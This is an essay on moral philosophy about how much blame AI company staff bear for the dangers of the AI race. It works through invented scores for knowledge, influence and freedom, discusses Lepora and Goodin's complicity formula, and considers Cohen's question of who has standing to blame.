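People are less forgiving when the person who follows instructions isn't a subordinate. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people in Britain about Adam, who tells Ben to attack a woman, and Ben, who attacks and kills her. When the researchers converted the ratings into percentages, Ben received 54.2% of the blame and Adam 45.8%. In another experiment, the gap was no longer statistically significant if Adam had wanted her dead, but participants still blamed Ben more if Adam had only wanted her hurt.

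Executives at AI companies don't want a catastrophe, so on this evidence the public might judge them more leniently than the people who do the work. But Ben beat a woman with his own hands, and no engineer is that close to a harm from AI. Adam also had no authority over Ben, whereas executives have authority over their staff. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people often blamed owners and other authorities for harm caused by a pet, robot or child in their charge, though unlike adult employees, none of these can resign.

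### Scoring three employees

The public's judgements show which factors people notice, but not how they ought to combine them. Suppose we score three invented employees from 0 to 1 on what they know about the danger, how much they influence it, and how free they are to refuse. The cluster engineer keeps the chips running. We can then either multiply each person's three scores or average them:

| Employee | Knowledge | Influence | Freedom | Multiplied | Averaged |
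|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer on a work visa | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| Pretraining researcher with vested shares | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.60 |
| Head of research | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.77 |

If we multiply the scores, the head of research is more than five times as much to blame as the pretraining researcher, and almost 70 times as much as the engineer. If we average them, she is only about 1.3 times as much to blame as the researcher and three times as much as the engineer. So two critics who agreed on all nine scores could still disagree about whether the leaders are almost entirely to blame or everyone is deeply implicated.

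Averaging the scores can't be right, because it lets a high score on one factor make up for a zero on another. A zero on any of these factors should clear a person, as it does when the scores are multiplied. An office cook who reads every risk report might score 0.8 for knowledge, 0.9 for freedom and 0 for influence. His average would be 0.57, more than twice the engineer's, for a danger he does nothing to create and can't reduce. Someone who works at gunpoint would also get a substantial average if he knew enough.

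But multiplying the factors obscures how similar the researcher and the head of research are, because nearly all of the gap between them comes from influence. The researcher knew almost as much as her boss and was just as free to leave. If we multiply only knowledge by freedom, the engineer scores 0.12, the researcher 0.72 and the head 0.81.

Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish the scope of a person's blame (what she is to blame for) from its degree (how much she is to blame for it). Influence mostly affects scope. Suppose a shop assistant steals £10 from the till and the manager steals £50, and both know what they are doing. The manager has five times as much to pay back, but he is hardly five times as dishonest. Similarly, the researcher is to blame for less of the danger than the head of research, but she is nearly as much to blame for her part.

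Each factor therefore has a minimum below which there is no blame for the danger, but they work differently above it:

- *Influence* must be more than zero, and beyond that it mainly sets how much a person has to answer for. It has to include the work itself as well as a say in decisions, since James Liang had little say at Volkswagen but made the cheating software work.
- *Knowledge* has a low minimum, which an employee meets if she has heard a credible warning about her work or could easily have found one. Above that, the better she understands the danger, the more she is to blame for ignoring it.
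- *Freedom* falls to zero only under something like duress. Above that, it is a scale on which a visa counts for a good deal and unvested shares for little.

Michael Zimmerman would set a much stricter minimum for knowledge. According to Philosophy News, he holds, much as Gideon Rosen does, that all blame is rooted in "witting wrongdoing". On that view, a knowledge score of 0.4 could not by itself make the engineer partly to blame.

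### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Philosophers have published a similar formula for judging people who contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, draw partly on experience of emergency medical work in conflict zones, where aid workers may have to deal with warlords to reach the sick. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets the formula out like this:

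blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the main act is. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and on whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the act was wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, her responsibility and blame are both zero. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame. Contribution includes how essential her help was, how close it came to the harm, whether she could reverse it and whether she helped make the plan. Shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants.

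If we set badness at 1 and use knowledge times freedom for responsibility and influence for contribution, the first half of the formula gives the same results as multiplying the scores, with 0.006 for the engineer, 0.072 for the researcher and 0.405 for the head of research. The second half can change these scores considerably. Suppose the researcher and the head both score 0.5 for shared purpose. The researcher rises to 0.432 and the head to 0.81, so the head is now less than twice as much to blame as the researcher. The engineer stays at 0.006 if she only wants to keep her visa and so scores 0 for shared purpose.

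It isn't obvious that AI staff should score anything for shared purpose. Lepora and Goodin have in mind people who approve of the wrong itself, and hardly anyone at an AI company wants a disaster. But if the wrong is gambling with other people's lives, an employee who accepts the gamble because she thinks her side must win shares the purpose, at least in part. An employee who thinks the gamble is unacceptable but keeps working there doesn't share it, though she probably scores higher for knowing that it is wrong.

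Under the formula, the person who applies pressure can also be more to blame than the one who gives in. georgia15's reading notes, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, reproduce an example in which a man kills a woman because someone else threatens to kill his wife if he refuses. The killer does the worse thing, but the person who threatened him is more to blame because he acted freely. For the same reason, a manager who got an engineer to hide a test result by threatening her visa might be more to blame than she was, although her excuse would be much weaker than the killer's.

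The formula applies only to people who contribute to a wrong that others commit. In their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin say that those who commit a wrong together are co-principals, each of whom bears full responsibility. A head of research who helps to plan the race may be a co-principal, and if so the formula understates her blame. The formula also can't show that the race is wrong. If it isn't, badness is zero, and the first half of everyone's score is zero too.

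### A safety researcher whose work helps the company compete

Suppose a safety researcher knows as much as the head of research, is as free to leave, and scores 0.2 for influence. Her scores multiply to 0.162, more than twice the pretraining researcher's 0.072. That seems perverse if her work makes models less dangerous. The scores measure how much influence she has but not whether it raises or lowers the danger.

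She may well do both, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also easier to sell. Lepora and Goodin would say that her good intentions don't cancel the harmful part. They accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, but they insist that the contribution is still wrong in itself. Admitting that her work does some harm is also useful in practice, because it gives her a reason to keep looking for ways to reduce it. She might publish the method so that every company can use it, or refuse to let the sales team exaggerate what it does.

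Still, it seems too harsh to call part of a safety researcher's work wrong if she can't do the good part without it. A surgeon can't operate without cutting, and we don't call the cut a small wrong that the cure outweighed. The harmful part counts against the researcher when she could have avoided it, or when the harm is larger than the benefit.

Whether her work does more to make the release safer or to speed up the race depends on what the company would do without her. If it would release the model on the same day anyway, her work makes the release safer and adds little to the race. If it would wait for her to finish, she helps to bring the release forward. Her work therefore does more to speed up a careful company than a reckless one. But a careful company also uses her results to decide whether to go ahead, so she can stop the release by reporting honestly that the model isn't ready.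 Her blame depends heavily on whether she would write that report and whether anyone would act on it.

### A junior employee who becomes senior

Suppose the cluster engineer gets a green card, moves into research and becomes head of research six years later. Her multiplied score rises from 0.006 to 0.405. We should judge each of her acts by what she knew and could do at the time, so her promotion doesn't make her more to blame for the work she did on a visa. Averaging her scores over the six years would also be misleading, because it would treat her early powerlessness as an excuse for what she does now.

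But what she knew before her promotion still matters. If she used to tell friends that the company tested its models too briefly, she can't say as head of research that the problem never occurred to her. Thompson argues that people with the knowledge and power to fix a defective organisation can be responsible for failing to do so, even if others designed it. She isn't to blame for the short testing schedule when she takes over, but if she leaves it unchanged for a few months, she shares the blame.

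Promotion usually comes in small steps, so there may be no day on which "I can't change anything" stops being true, and an employee can easily go on believing it out of habit. One precaution is to write down, while she is still junior, what she would change if she were in charge, and to reread the list after each promotion.

### False precision and the right to blame

These numbers are invented, and nobody could defend a score of 0.072 against one of 0.08. But the order of the three employees doesn't depend on such details. If the pretraining researcher had twice the influence and the head of research had half, their multiplied scores would be about 0.14 and 0.20, so the head's would still be higher. It would no longer be five times as high, though, so nobody should use the scores to say how many times more one employee is to blame than another. The scores are useful because a critic who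 uses them has to say which fact about an employee she is relying on, and what she would conclude if that fact were different.

Another objection is that outsiders have no right to blame AI staff at all. In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished whether a criticism is sound from whether the critic is in a position to make it. A critic may lack that position because he has done the same thing, as an engineer at OpenAI might if he called Anthropic's engineers reckless for racing. He may also lack it because he helped bring about what he condemns, as an investor might if he had pressed for the faster releases he now criticises.

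Most members of the public have done neither. A person who pays for a chatbot gives the company a little money, but she can still object to how it tests its models. The testing is her business too, because if the critics are right about the danger, she is exposed to it. A hypocrite's criticism can also be true. The OpenAI engineer has reason to be embarrassed by his own conduct, but that conduct isn't evidence that Anthropic's staff are being careful.

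Outsiders know less about the facts. They can look up an engineer's job title, but they rarely know what she has read, what she has argued for in meetings or whether she depends on a visa. It is therefore reasonable for them to start with her rank, but they shouldn't rely on it alone if she is willing to answer questions. A close colleague knows much more about her, but if he does the same work, he has to be ready to answer the same questions himself.
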